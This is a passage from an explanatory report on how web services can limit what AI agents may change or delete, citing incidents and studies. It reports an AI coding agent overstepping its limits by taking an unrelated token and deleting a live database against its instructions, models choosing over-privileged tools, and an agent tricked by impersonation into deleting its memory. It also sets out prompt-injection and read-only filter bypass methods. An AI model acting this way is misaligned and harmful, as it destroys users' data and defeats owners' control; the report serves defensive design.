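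### The same access as the user, with a declared purpose

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose in *Towards an Agent-First Web* that an agent acting for a person should have the same right of access as that person. In return, the agent would state in each request who it is, whom it represents and what it intends to do. Sites would limit how fast agents could send requests instead of blocking them all.

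This would remove the penalty for honesty, which is the main weakness of Amazon's rule. Publishers could also earn money from agents that never look at advertisements, because an agent would owe whatever its user would owe. For example, a publisher could sell subscriptions measured in tokens.

The declaration is the weak point. Bandara and colleagues compare it to the way browsers identify themselves now, and a browser's User-Agent string proves nothing. An operator's signature would show who made the declaration but not whether it was true. The thief who opened Marta's account with a stolen password could send "book a room" as the purpose and then change the payout account. A stated purpose becomes useful if the site holds the agent to it, for example by refusing a payout change in any session declared for booking. The site would then rely on its own check, and even a false declaration would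 limit what the thief could do in that session.

### A person who answers for the agent

Identity binding goes further by tying each agent to a person or company responsible for its actions. If an agent booked fifty rooms and cancelled them all at the last minute, the hotels would know whom to ask for compensation. A company's signature alone can't provide this, because millions of users may share it.

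The benefit of binding an agent to a person's identity depends on what the site already knows about that person. When a customer's agent signs in to her account, the site already has her name, card and bank account, so binding adds little. It would help more with visitors who have no account, or with agents that open accounts in invented names. But criminals would use unbound agents, so binding would deter them only if sites refused all such agents. Even then, criminals could use stolen identities or programs that pose as people.

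Requiring agents to identify their users would harm people who have good reasons not to give their names. EFF's brief describes a study that used automated browsers to send booking requests to Airbnb hosts. Guests with distinctively African American names were 16 percent less likely to be accepted than otherwise identical guests with distinctively white names. Journalists at ProPublica used a program posing as an ordinary shopper to show that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many customers. Neither investigation would have worked well if the researchers and journalists had had to disclose who was running the software. People who use an agent to read about an illness or a divorce lawyer also have no reason to tell each site who they are.

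A site can limit the loss of privacy by asking for a name only when it needs one. It doesn't need one to show a public page. A hotel taking a booking needs someone who will pay, and the customer's account usually identifies that person already. To block an abusive customer, a site could use a Hashed User ID instead of a name, and giving each site a different ID would keep sites from using it to track the customer elsewhere. The agent's operator would still know which user each ID belongs to, and the user would have to trust the operator not to disclose it.

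### Who would decide which agents get in

If sites admit only agents they recognise, whoever keeps the list of recognised agents gains power over the web. The IETF group drafting Web Bot Auth is chartered to avoid creating "choke points". Defenders of the design usually reply to critics that it has no central authority, since operators publish their own keys and every site can choose which domains to trust.

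That is a fair description of the protocol, but most site owners will not compile their own lists. They will use the settings of the company that filters their traffic. Two such companies, Cloudflare and Akamai, handled about half of the popular sites that Chen and colleagues tested. A new operator with a valid signature could be shut out of much of the web because neither company had approved it yet. The charter can't prevent that, since it governs the standard and not what companies do with it. Filtering companies could reduce the risk by publishing their criteria, offering appeals and letting site owners admit agents themselves.

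Agents that run on the user's own computer, such as Comet's, are harder to identify. The operator could sign their requests from its own server, but an operator that didn't want its browser identified could leave out the signature and make the browser look like Chrome. To enforce a rule against that, a site would need proof of what software every visitor is running, including human visitors. This proof, called attestation, usually relies on the maker of the device or operating system to vouch for the software. Educated Guesswork objects that sites could then prevent people from using the software they choose. Attestation would also give a few large technology companies a say in which browsers work. A site can therefore either have a rule that local agents must declare themselves, which dishonest operators will ignore, or enforce the rule by requiring attestation from every visitor, which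 seems a heavy burden to impose just to recognise shopping agents.

### A file that states what agents may do

A more modest proposal is a file, agent-permissions.json, in which a site states what agents may do there. Unlike robots.txt, it would cover actions as well as pages. The hotel site could state that agents may read room pages and submit the booking form but not change a payout account. Bandara and colleagues propose a similar file, agents.txt.

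Such a file would help operators who want to follow a site's rules but don't know them. Many sites block AI page fetchers without ever having disallowed them in robots.txt, so even a careful operator can't tell what the owner wants. A clear file might also make it harder for an operator to claim it didn't know the rules, although a court would still have to decide whether they bound the operator.

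But the file can't stop a request, and an impostor would ignore it. Amazon had already told Perplexity what it wanted in its terms, in conversations and finally in a lawyer's letter, so a file would have added nothing.

An honest operator's agent may still break the file's rules, depending on how it applies them. If the operator gives the file to the model as text to read, hidden instructions on a hotel's page may override it. Having ordinary code outside the model read the file and block forbidden actions before the browser sends them is safer. The hotel site can't see which method an agent uses, so the site itself still has to check every request to change a payout account.

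## How read access turns into write or delete access

Checking every request protects a site only if the check covers what the request does. Otherwise, an agent can gain more access than anyone meant to give it, which security engineers call privilege escalation. There are at least five ways for an agent with read access, or some other narrow permission, to gain the ability to change or delete data. Each has a documented case, the oldest from 2005.

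### Links that delete

In May 2005, users of an online organiser called Backpack complained that their pages were disappearing. Its maker, 37signals, blamed Google Web Accelerator, a program for speeding up browsing. *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a warning on 37signals' blog Signal v. Noise, explains that the accelerator fetched whatever was behind the links on each page a user opened, so that the next page would appear at once if the user clicked. Some of Backpack's links deleted things through ordinary GET requests, so fetching one had the same effect as clicking it.

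The accelerator bypassed both of Backpack's safeguards. The first was the login requirement, which had kept search crawlers from reaching the delete links because they had no account. The accelerator ran alongside the user's browser, where the user was already signed in, so it could follow links that only the user was meant to see. The second was a box asking "Are you sure you want to delete this?", which developers commonly added. Code in the page displayed the box when somebody clicked the link, but the accelerator requested the address without clicking, so the box never appeared.

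Some readers of the blog reported similar trouble. One lost sales leads from a company database, and another couldn't stay signed in to webmail because the accelerator kept following the sign-out link. But a third reader tested pages with delete links and lost nothing, and a fourth suspected that Google was showing people stored copies of each other's pages. 37signals published no logs showing what happened to each missing page.

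People then argued about who was at fault. Under the HTTP standard of the time, GET "SHOULD NOT" do anything except retrieve, and several readers concluded that Backpack was badly built. David Heinemeier Hansson, one of its developers, replied that many developers had treated pages behind a sign-in as a reasonable exception. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, pointed out that the official definition of "SHOULD NOT" allows exceptions. The developers may therefore not have broken the standard, but the accelerator still had no way to detect which links were exceptions.

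37signals fixed the problem on its side by refusing any request that the accelerator had labelled as an advance fetch. Deaton (2005), in *Google Web Accelerator*, quotes Google's explanation from that October that the program skipped encrypted pages and any address containing a question mark. This rule would have stopped the program from fetching Fielding's example, "page?do=delete", but not "page/delete", which could perform the same action.

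Neither fix helps much with AI agents. An undeclared agent doesn't label its requests, and an agent working in a browser opens encrypted pages too. If Marta asks an agent in her own browser to list her guesthouse's rooms, it is signed in as her and may open links to find out where they lead. Opening a plain link marked "Remove" could delete one of her listings. An agent can read the word "Remove", which the accelerator ignored, but it may find an unlabelled picture of a dustbin harder to interpret. Sites can prevent these deletions by following the HTTP standard's rule against deleting by GET, but they still have to check whether a visitor is allowed to remove a room.

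### A database that took changes from anyone

Some servers check who is signed in but not whether that person may take the action. OWASP, a non-profit group that catalogues common security flaws, calls this broken function level authorisation. Suppose the hotel site shows a "Refund" button only to its own staff, but the address behind the button accepts requests from any account. Honest guests wouldn't notice the missing check because they can't see the button, but a guest's agent that found the address, perhaps in the page's code, could issue refunds.

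Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had a more extreme version of the fault. On 31 January 2026, the security company Wiz found that it could read and change the site's entire database without signing in. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* traces this to missing access rules. Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases, and the code sent to every visitor's browser contained a Supabase key.

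Supabase intends this kind of key to be public, since it only identifies the project that a request is for, so publishing it was not itself a mistake. The protection should come from row-level security, a set of database rules that determine which visitors may read or change which records. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone with the key had roughly the access of an administrator. Fortune (2026) also reports that the access extended to anyone on the internet, "not just logged-in users".

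The readable data included about 35,000 email addresses, 4,060 private conversations and the access tokens of 1.5 million agents. Anyone with an agent's token could post and send messages as that agent, so reading the tokens was enough to write as any of these agents, even if the database had blocked all direct changes. Some of the private conversations contained working credentials for OpenAI's systems, so the leak reached beyond Moltbook.

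The database also accepted direct changes. Wiz reported the fault at 22:06 UTC, and by 00:13 Moltbook had made two rounds of fixes that closed the most sensitive tables. Eighteen minutes later, Wiz found that it could still alter public posts, and it rewrote the title and text of one to prove it. Read and write permissions are separate rules, and the early fixes had focused on the leak. Moltbook blocked such edits at 00:44 and closed the last exposed tables at 01:00.

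Agents may follow instructions hidden in the posts they read, and an attacker could have put such instructions into a popular post, where thousands of agents could have read them. Wiz does not report that anyone did this, but says the exposure raises questions about all the posts, votes and scores from that period. At least one other researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same fault independently, so it wasn't hard to find. Wiz's timeline doesn't include issuing new tokens to the agents, and a copied token keeps working until somebody replaces it.

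Moltbook had no way to tell whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script, and Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million agents. Better identity checks on the site would have made those numbers more accurate, but they would not have protected the database, which visitors could reach without going through the site's checks.

### A read-only filter in front of an account that can write

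A company may want an agent to answer questions from its database without being able to change anything. Companies often do this with an MCP server, a program that gives AI agents access to tools or data through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. The agent writes a query in SQL, the language most databases use, and the server runs it through a database account stored in the server's settings. If that account can also write, only the server's filtering of queries can stop the agent from changing data.

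Anthropic published a server of this kind in November 2024 as a model for other developers. It worked with PostgreSQL, a widely used database. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) shows how its filter failed. For every query, the server did three things:

1. It opened a read-only transaction. A transaction is a group of commands that the database handles as a unit, and PostgreSQL refuses all changes inside a read-only one until it ends.
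2. It ran the agent's query.
3. It cancelled the transaction.

If an agent sent only a command to delete every table, PostgreSQL rejected it, as intended. But the design relied on the transaction staying open while the agent's query ran, and the library that the server used to talk to PostgreSQL accepted several commands at once. If the first command ended the transaction, the next one ran outside it, with all the permissions of the underlying account. When the server reached its third step, there was nothing left to cancel, and in Datadog's demonstration the tables had already been deleted.

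A person can get a query run on a database they have no access to. In a hypothetical example from Datadog, a customer tells a company's chatbot that the database is about to move and asks it to run a certain query exactly as written. The chatbot's agent is then a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own access for someone who lacks it.

Datadog's patch sends each query as a prepared statement, which PostgreSQL limits to one command, so a query can no longer end the transaction and then run more commands. The patch also closes the connection after every query instead of keeping it open for the next user. Datadog recommends a database account with restricted permissions in any case. Such an account would have prevented the deletion, but it would not have stopped a user from changing the settings of a shared connection. In another demonstration, Datadog cut the time limit for queries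 to one millisecond, which made other people's queries on that connection fail.

A researcher reported the flaw eight days after the server's release. Datadog, unaware of this, reported it again in April 2025 and supplied the patch. Zed Industries, which maintains its own version of the server, released the fix the day it received it. Anthropic corrected its source code on 29 May and archived the project as unready for production use, but it did not release a corrected package. In August the faulty package still had about 21,000 downloads a week, though probably far fewer users, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. Datadog describes what an attacker could do but doesn't report that anyone did it.

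OSV's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025), a security advisory, covers a database server by ExecuteAutomation that accepted any query beginning with SELECT, SQL's command for reading data. The server ignored everything after that first word when checking the query. Even a single SELECT can call a function stored in the database that changes data or cuts off another user's work.

In July 2026 the security tester Maximilian Hildebrand reported ways around the read-only mode of 14 MCP servers for SQL databases. Vivek (2026), in *MCP Servers for SQL*, sorts them into three types:

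| What the server did | What it assumed | Why that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked a list of dangerous commands | The list was complete | It left out a command that could, for example, change a user's password |
| Checked that the query looked like a read | The query contained nothing else | Further commands followed, or the query contained a hidden write |
| Pasted the agent's inputs into a ready-made command | The inputs were plain values | An input could itself contain a command |

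The 14 included MariaDB's official server, so a database's own makers can get this wrong. In at least one case, on PostgreSQL, Hildebrand combined the flaws and could run programs of his choice on the database's machine. Vivek's summary is second-hand and comes from the founder of a company that sells an alternative. It also dates Datadog's study to April 2026, which is eight months too late. It omits the number of servers Hildebrand tested, so the 14 can't be turned into a rate.

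A broader search by Akamai found fewer problems. It used an automated tool to review about 300 official MCP servers and in 2026 presented flaws in three. The server for Apache Doris, a database for analysing large amounts of data, left one input to its queries unchecked, so an attacker could run any command. Its developers patched this in December 2025. The server for Apache Pinot let anyone who could reach it run queries without signing in. StarTree, which maintains it, added an optional sign-in, but Akamai says the weak check on queries remains. Alibaba's server for its database service revealed the names and structure of tables to strangers, and Alibaba declined to change it.

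Only the Doris flaw clearly turns read access into write access, and Alibaba's is a leak. The count of three servers in 300 may also be too low, because it includes only what Akamai's tool found. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Doris-Mcp-Server package*, Doris had a second flaw, fixed in version 0.6.0, that let someone with a valid read-only account make changes through the server. Akamai lists 0.6 among the versions affected by the flaw it found, so an owner who upgraded to fix one flaw apparently still had the other.

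*Exposed by Design* (2026) tested internet-accessible MCP servers and disclosed 68 vulnerabilities. Some let attackers inject commands into database queries, but many have nothing to do with read-only modes. The study attributes the vulnerabilities to a change in how people use MCP, which was designed for programs running on the same computer and later gained network access without matching security settings.

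A leaky filter matters much less if the account behind it can only read. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared the permissions listed in the setup instructions of 254 public MCP servers for SQL databases with the operations in the servers' code. For 207 of them, or 81.5 percent, the instructions called for more permissions than the code appeared to need. The instructions for 47 servers called for unrestricted control of the database, although 31 of those servers only read and added records. One server's instructions recommended an administrator's account for reading three tables of technical information.

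These figures describe instructions, which a careful owner may ignore. Ma and colleagues also couldn't count queries that exist only when the server runs. If a server executes whatever SQL an agent writes, its code may contain few operations, so the comparison could exaggerate the excess permissions. But an excess permission is also most dangerous on this kind of server, because the agent decides how to use it.

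Ma and colleagues demonstrated this with a reporting server that was only supposed to read data but whose account had administrative rights. After they planted misleading text in the material the agent was working from, the server deleted a table of users' names and email addresses. The database's log accurately showed an administrative operation by a valid account, which didn't help anyone trying to spot the problem. If several servers share one account, the database also can't distinguish the reporting server from the maintenance server.

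### A token that could do more than its job

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the company's live database with a token that PocketOS had created for managing web addresses. The token was never read-only, but the case shows that a token created for a narrow purpose can carry broader permissions.

PocketOS's founder, Crane, gives the most detailed account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it came across credentials that didn't match. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems. It had no token for this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated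 to its task.

Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains, but it also worked for everything else in the account. The agent sent a single request, Railway's system required no confirmation, and nine seconds later the volume with the live data was gone. The backups that Railway kept with the volume disappeared too. The newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old.

The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, but the companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Rental companies that had signed up within those three months no longer had accounts in the restored system, but the payment service kept billing them.

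When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it said that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had broken its instructions against destructive commands. This is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible account whether or not it is true. It matters more that the instructions were only text for the model to read, and nothing outside the model enforced them.

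Crane and Railway disagree about how far Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane writes that they can't be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that each is "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab's reply for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace and for one project, which the owner can narrow to a single environment. PocketOS's token was the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's screens didn't make the choice clear and that the easiest option gave too much access.

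Railway seems to be right that narrower tokens existed, but they might not have saved PocketOS. They limit where a token works, not what it can do there. A token for managing the live system's domains would have had to work in the live environment, and from Abdelwahab's description, it could apparently have deleted a volume there too. The only option on the list with fine-grained permissions is a sign-in method for outside applications. Crane's complaint about operations is therefore valid, though the one about environments isn't. A token limited to staging would have prevented the loss if it had been the only one the agent found.

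Railway also gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion request sent directly by a program took effect at once. Like Backpack's confirmation box, the delay protected only people who used the page. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to every deletion and to the backups.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway later recovered it, according to Tom's Hardware and Abdelwahab, who writes that the customer is "back up with all their data". Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, and Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. ThreatCluster's *AI Agent Deletes PocketOS Database in Seconds Due to Misconfigured API Token* puts the recovery within an hour of the incident, which can't be right if Crane was still waiting the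 following evening.

Sources also differ on the date of the deletion. ThreatCluster gives 25 April, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is dated 27 April, which may be when the reports reached the OECD. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* gives 24 April. Crane's account supports 24 April, since it places the deletion on a Friday afternoon, the day after Railway's 23 April announcement.

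### Choosing a stronger tool than the task needs

When the PocketOS agent met an obstacle, it turned to something more powerful. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) measured how often language models do this when nobody is attacking them. The researchers wrote 544 scenarios, each with a task and six simulated tools, any of which could complete the task alone. Three were ordinary tools, and three did the same job with more authority, for example by writing directly to a database and skipping the usual checks.

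In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The agent tries the ordinary enrolment tool and gets a temporary service error. It could try again or use one of two other ordinary tools. Instead, it uses an administrator's tool that forces the enrolment, then reports success.

Every ordinary tool failed in this way the first time an agent tried it, and worked the second time. The powerful tools always worked. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool while there was still an ordinary one it hadn't tried. They tested 11 models. Combining their results for the different types of risk gives these overall rates:

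| Model | Scenarios with an over-privileged choice |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.6% |

The errors had a large effect. GPT-5.2 made an over-privileged choice in 53 scenarios, but it did so as its first action in only five. It had already tried one ordinary tool in 13 scenarios and two in the other 35. An owner who tests an agent while every system is working may therefore see very little of this behaviour.

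It's hard to say how the rates would carry over to real work. The test is harsher than ordinary use, since real tools don't all fail the first time. But the definition is lenient, because it doesn't count agents that try each ordinary tool once and then turn to a powerful one, even though a second try would have worked. The tools were also simulated, and companies have since released newer models. The differences between models are probably more informative than any single percentage, but a site can't choose which models its visitors use, so it has to plan for the worse ones.

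Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce over-privileged tool choices. Yang and colleagues tested this training on two small models, and both became much less willing to do harm on request. But over-privileged choices fell from 68.8 to 62.5 percent in one and rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent in the other. Enrolling a student isn't a harmful request, so a model trained to refuse harmful ones has no obvious reason to hesitate over how it does the enrolling. Training aimed at tool choice worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's over-privileged choices from 64.9 to 27.0 percent.

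An agent may not know which tool is the powerful one. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models in October, adding a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". The labels cut over-privileged choices by up to half. Labels of the same length that gave a tool's response time had no such effect, so the models were responding to the information about privilege and not just to extra text.

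On most models, however, the labels mainly delayed the use of powerful tools, as agents tried all the ordinary tools first and then used a powerful one anyway. Combining a label with an instruction to use the least privilege worked better. In the best result, agents completed 51.1 percent of the scenarios without using a powerful tool, up from 18.8 percent. In the rest, they used one or didn't finish.

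These agents had permission to use all six tools, so no access check failed. The hotel site would have the same problem if it gave booking agents one tool for changing the dates of a stay and another for editing any record. When the date tool timed out, some agents would edit the record directly without checking that the room was free. The guest would get the new dates, and two parties might arrive for one room.

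### Where a false identity comes in

Nobody in these five cases had to pretend to be another company's agent. A false identity could still help an attacker on some of the routes:

| Route | Who acted in the documented case | What a false agent name would add |
|---|---|---|
| A read request that changes data | The users' own software, signed in as them | Entry to public pages that a filter reserves for known bots, but not to pages behind a sign-in |
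| A missing permission check | Researchers who hadn't signed in | Little, if the server also accepts strangers |
| A read-only filter before a powerful account | Researchers playing an ordinary chatbot user | Entry to a server that admits known agents by name |
| A token with too much scope | A genuine agent with a valid token | Nothing, because the token is enough |
| A stronger tool than the task needs | Genuine agents in a simulation | Entry, if the site offers its tools to known agents by name |

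In the last route, an impostor with access would deliberately choose a tool with more privileges than the task requires. The finding about over-privileged choices matters because honest agents also choose such tools.

Knowing who is visiting can help on these routes. Abdelwahab notes that Railway treated the agent's request exactly as it would have treated one from a developer or an automated script. If Railway had known the request came from an agent, it could have held the deletion until a person confirmed it. But the agent used a common command-line program and an ordinary token, and nothing in the request identified it as coming from an agent. A delay on all deletions would have worked without identifying the requester.

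A read-only filter and an identity check can also fail together. Suppose the hotel site opens an MCP server so that well-known companies' agents can search for free rooms, and it recognises those agents by name alone. The search tool has a read-only filter like the one Datadog broke, but it uses a database account that can change every table. An impostor gives the name of ChatGPT's agent, gets past the filter and redirects the income of every guesthouse on the site, including Marta's. Checking signatures would stop this impostor. Using an account that could only read the list of rooms would stop the impostor too, as well as the real ChatGPT agent if a hotel's room description had misled it into sending the same query.

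## Limiting what an agent may change or delete

The hotel site's owner can give each agent only the access that its task needs. This takes six steps:

1. List every request that changes or deletes something.
2. Rank each one by the harm it could do and how easily the site could reverse it.
3. Require proof that the user permitted the action.
4. Give the agent a token that covers only that action and soon expires.
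5. Enforce the limit at the database as well as in the website's code.
6. Ask the user again before doing anything irreversible.

The owner carries out the first two steps in advance and repeats them whenever the site changes. The other four apply to live requests. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers of public services and established businesses, proposes three checks for these requests: who sent the request, whether the person's permission covers this exact action and is still valid, and whether the action stays within the service's own limits.

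Loosemore's diagram attaches the rule "No signature, no entry" to the first check. Applying this rule to every agent would turn away most of those working for real customers, because few of them provide a signature. The text of the briefing is more careful, with limits on the action itself for the many agents expected to look exactly like the signed-in customer.

### Finding the requests that do damage

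The list of requests that change or delete something should come from the site's code, because a server may accept requests that no visible button sends. It should include links that change something through GET, functions that only staff normally see, and any tools the site offers through an MCP server. To find requests missing from the list, the owner can run a test copy of the site on a database account that can't write, and use every page. Any request that fails would probably have changed something, though often something trivial, such as the time of the last visit. This method misses effects outside the database, such as charging a card or sending an email, so the owner also has to search the code for calls to other companies' systems.

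Pages that display access tokens or passwords belong on the list too, even though loading them changes nothing.

When ranking the requests, the owner should consider whether the site could reverse the consequences as well as the database entry. The hotel site can restore Marta's old bank account number in a second, but it may never recover income already sent to a thief, so a change of payout account ranks close to deleting the account. The owner should also consider the number of requests. One unused booking costs a hotel little, but an agent that booked every room in Porto for a festival weekend and then cancelled would do serious harm, even if each request looked mild.

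### A display name as proof of permission

The third step must require proof that an impostor cannot copy. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that accepted a name as proof. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal AI assistant. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. One agent, Ash, belonged to a person called Chris.

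A researcher who wasn't Ash's owner repeatedly asked it for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's user ID, which doesn't change with the display name, wasn't Chris's, and refused again.

Next the researcher, still displaying the name Chris, opened a new private channel. Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation from there, and it accepted the researcher as its owner. On the researcher's instructions, Ash deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of dealings with people. The researcher also changed Ash's name and replaced its administrator.

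This is one success against one agent, and several researchers had tried and failed to pose as the owner before anyone found the gap between channels, so it doesn't show how often the trick works. But the trick required no technical skill, and after the two weeks ended, a researcher used the same method to make Ash email a false accusation about a named person to all its contacts.

Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions. That would help on Discord, but the check would still depend on the model comparing each sender's ID with the owner's. It would be safer for the ordinary program that passes messages to the model to compare the IDs and block privileged commands from anyone but the owner. The list of administrators should also be stored where the agent can't edit it. Ash could rewrite its own operating instructions, so anyone who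 persuaded it to do so could change who was in charge.

The hotel site would make the same mistake if its support desk changed a payout account because a chat message had the name "Marta" on it. Marta would give better proof by signing in on the site's own page and approving a description of what her agent may do.

The site should store the exact terms she approves rather than a link to them, because a linked document can change after she approves it. In another of the Discord experiments, a researcher persuaded Ash to keep a link to a "constitution" that the researcher could edit. The researcher later added a list of banned members, and Ash removed them from the server.

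### Delegation, impersonation and what a token records

Once Marta has approved the task, the site can issue a token for it. Many sites do this with OAuth, a family of standards that lets a user give an outside program access to an account without sharing the password. One of these standards, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, covers programs that act for someone else and distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the token identifies only Marta, so the site can't distinguish the agent from her. Under delegation, the token also identifies the agent, so the site can tell that it is acting for Marta.

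"Impersonation" here means an arrangement that the site permits, not an attack. It needn't give the agent full access, since the standard allows an impersonation token to be limited in scope, short-lived or valid only once. Delegation adds a record of who is acting, which lets the site apply stricter rules to agents, cancel one agent's access without signing Marta out, and find that agent's actions in its logs.

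To get a token, the agent's software sends the issuing server a token that identifies the user and, optionally, a second that identifies the agent. Without the second token, the agent can only impersonate the user, not act as a delegate. A service that requires delegation should refuse any request without the second token.

For a booking in Porto, Marta's token might record the following:

| What to record | Field in the token | Example |
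|---|---|---|
| User | sub | Marta's account |
| Agent | act | ChatGPT's agent |
| Action | scope | Create a booking |
| Where the token works | aud | The hotel site's booking system |
| Amount | None in RFC 8693 | At most €200 in total |
| Expiry | exp | 15 minutes after issue |

The server should sign the token so that the agent can't raise its own limit. RFC 8693 defines no field for a sum of money, so the site can add its own field or use RFC 9396, a later OAuth standard that has a field for details such as the amount of a payment.

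When an agent passes part of its task to another agent, the token can list the whole chain. RFC 8693 requires services to base access decisions only on the token's top-level claims and the agent currently acting. The earlier names are informational, so a site shouldn't admit an unknown agent just because a well-known company is among them.

Short lifetimes matter because the new token may keep working until it expires, even if Marta cancels the one that the agent exchanged for it. One example token in the standard lasts 60 seconds. *How AI Agents Get Impersonated (and How to Stop It)*, by Zitadel, which sells identity software, recommends that a token expire when the task ends and that the service tie it to a secret key, so that a stolen copy is useless without the key.

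McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an April proposal, that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to record the acting agent across different kinds of token. Two services may therefore record the same delegation differently.

A larger problem is that delegation depends on the agent asking for a token. An agent in Marta's own browser can use her cookie instead, which amounts to impersonation with no limits. The site then has to rely on its database and on asking Marta again.

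### A signed permission to buy

Payment companies have done more than most to record what a user allowed. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, in September 2025. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that develops sign-in standards, said it would draw on AP2 for its own specifications. AP2 relies on mandates, which Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes as signed objects that record what a user has authorised an agent to do.

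A checkout mandate tells the merchant what the agent may buy. A payment mandate tells the companies handling the payment how much it may spend and by what means. Each mandate can start as "open", containing the user's conditions, and end as "closed", covering one particular purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out the sequence for a purchase in the user's absence. If the hotel site supported it, Marta's booking would go like this:

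1. The agent drafts Marta's conditions, for example one night in any of three named rooms for at most €200.
2. A trusted screen shows her the conditions, and she approves them with her fingerprint.
3. The software behind the screen signs the open mandates. They contain the agent's public key, so only the holder of the matching private key can use them.
4. The agent chooses a room, and the hotel site returns a signed checkout with the room and price.
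5. The agent signs closed mandates for that checkout.
6. The company that holds Marta's payment details checks the payment mandate against her budget and issues a payment token.
7. The hotel site checks that the purchase matches both the checkout it signed and Marta's conditions. It then starts the payment and returns a receipt.

No language model may run the trusted screen or carry out any of the checks. The seventh step fails if hidden text in a room description persuades the agent to book a suite that isn't on Marta's list, and the sixth fails if the agent chooses a listed room that now costs €900. The merchant can also return an error that brings Marta back to approve the purchase herself.

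AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends that an open mandate last only as long as the agent needs it, and an example mandate in the documentation expires after an hour. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what each party approved, but the protocol doesn't determine who bears the loss.

The specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, yet it relies on the agent not to reuse an open mandate for a second purchase unless the merchant or payment company rejected the first. A hijacked agent would ignore that rule. The hotel site should therefore record each open mandate it accepts and refuse to accept it again. That wouldn't stop a second purchase at another merchant, so the company holding Marta's payment details should keep the same kind of record.

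AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign the mandates instead of the user. The signature then proves only that the provider vouches for Marta's approval. A merchant that accepts such mandates needs a list of providers it trusts, which again raises the question of who maintains the list.

The protocol covers purchases and has no predefined permission for changing a payout account or deleting a listing. However, its pattern of approved conditions, a short expiry and a signed receipt would also suit those actions.

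A site also cannot expect most agents to arrive with a mandate yet. In August 2026 AP2 was still at version 0.2. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a set of rules for shopping by agents, uses mandates only if both the business and the agent's platform support them, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*. EMVCo, which writes technical standards for card payments, was still developing its own way to register and retrieve a consumer's permission in October, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). PYMNTS also found that 56 percent of consumers would let an agent search and compare products, but only 37 percent would let it authorise payments. Many users may prefer AP2's other mode, in which they see the final purchase and approve it directly.

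### When the agent may do more than its user

A valid token isn't enough if the agent has wider permissions than the person it serves. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define this form of the confused deputy exactly. Let R be the set of permissions, so that (x, y) ∈ R means that x may access y. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for a user and

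(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

In one example, an employee asks a company's agent for everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, because it also performs administrative tasks. If the agent runs the query with its own permissions, the employee gets the salaries.

The service must check whether the user may access the resource and refuse the request if not, even if the agent itself has permission. It must take the user's identity from the verified token or session, not from the agent's message, because a misled agent could name someone with more access.

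That check stops a guest from using the hotel site's own chatbot to change Marta's payout account. It doesn't stop hidden text from misleading Marta's agent into changing it, because Marta has permission to make that change, even though the hotel owner who wrote the text doesn't. Siu and colleagues treat this as a separate attack, prompt injection, and their test for it requires knowing which piece of text caused the agent's action. They accept that real systems can only approximate this.

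The hotel site can't see inside the agent at all, but it knows what Marta approved. It can therefore add a condition and allow an action only if all three of these are true:

- The user may access the resource.
- The agent may access the resource.
- The user's grant for this task covers the action.

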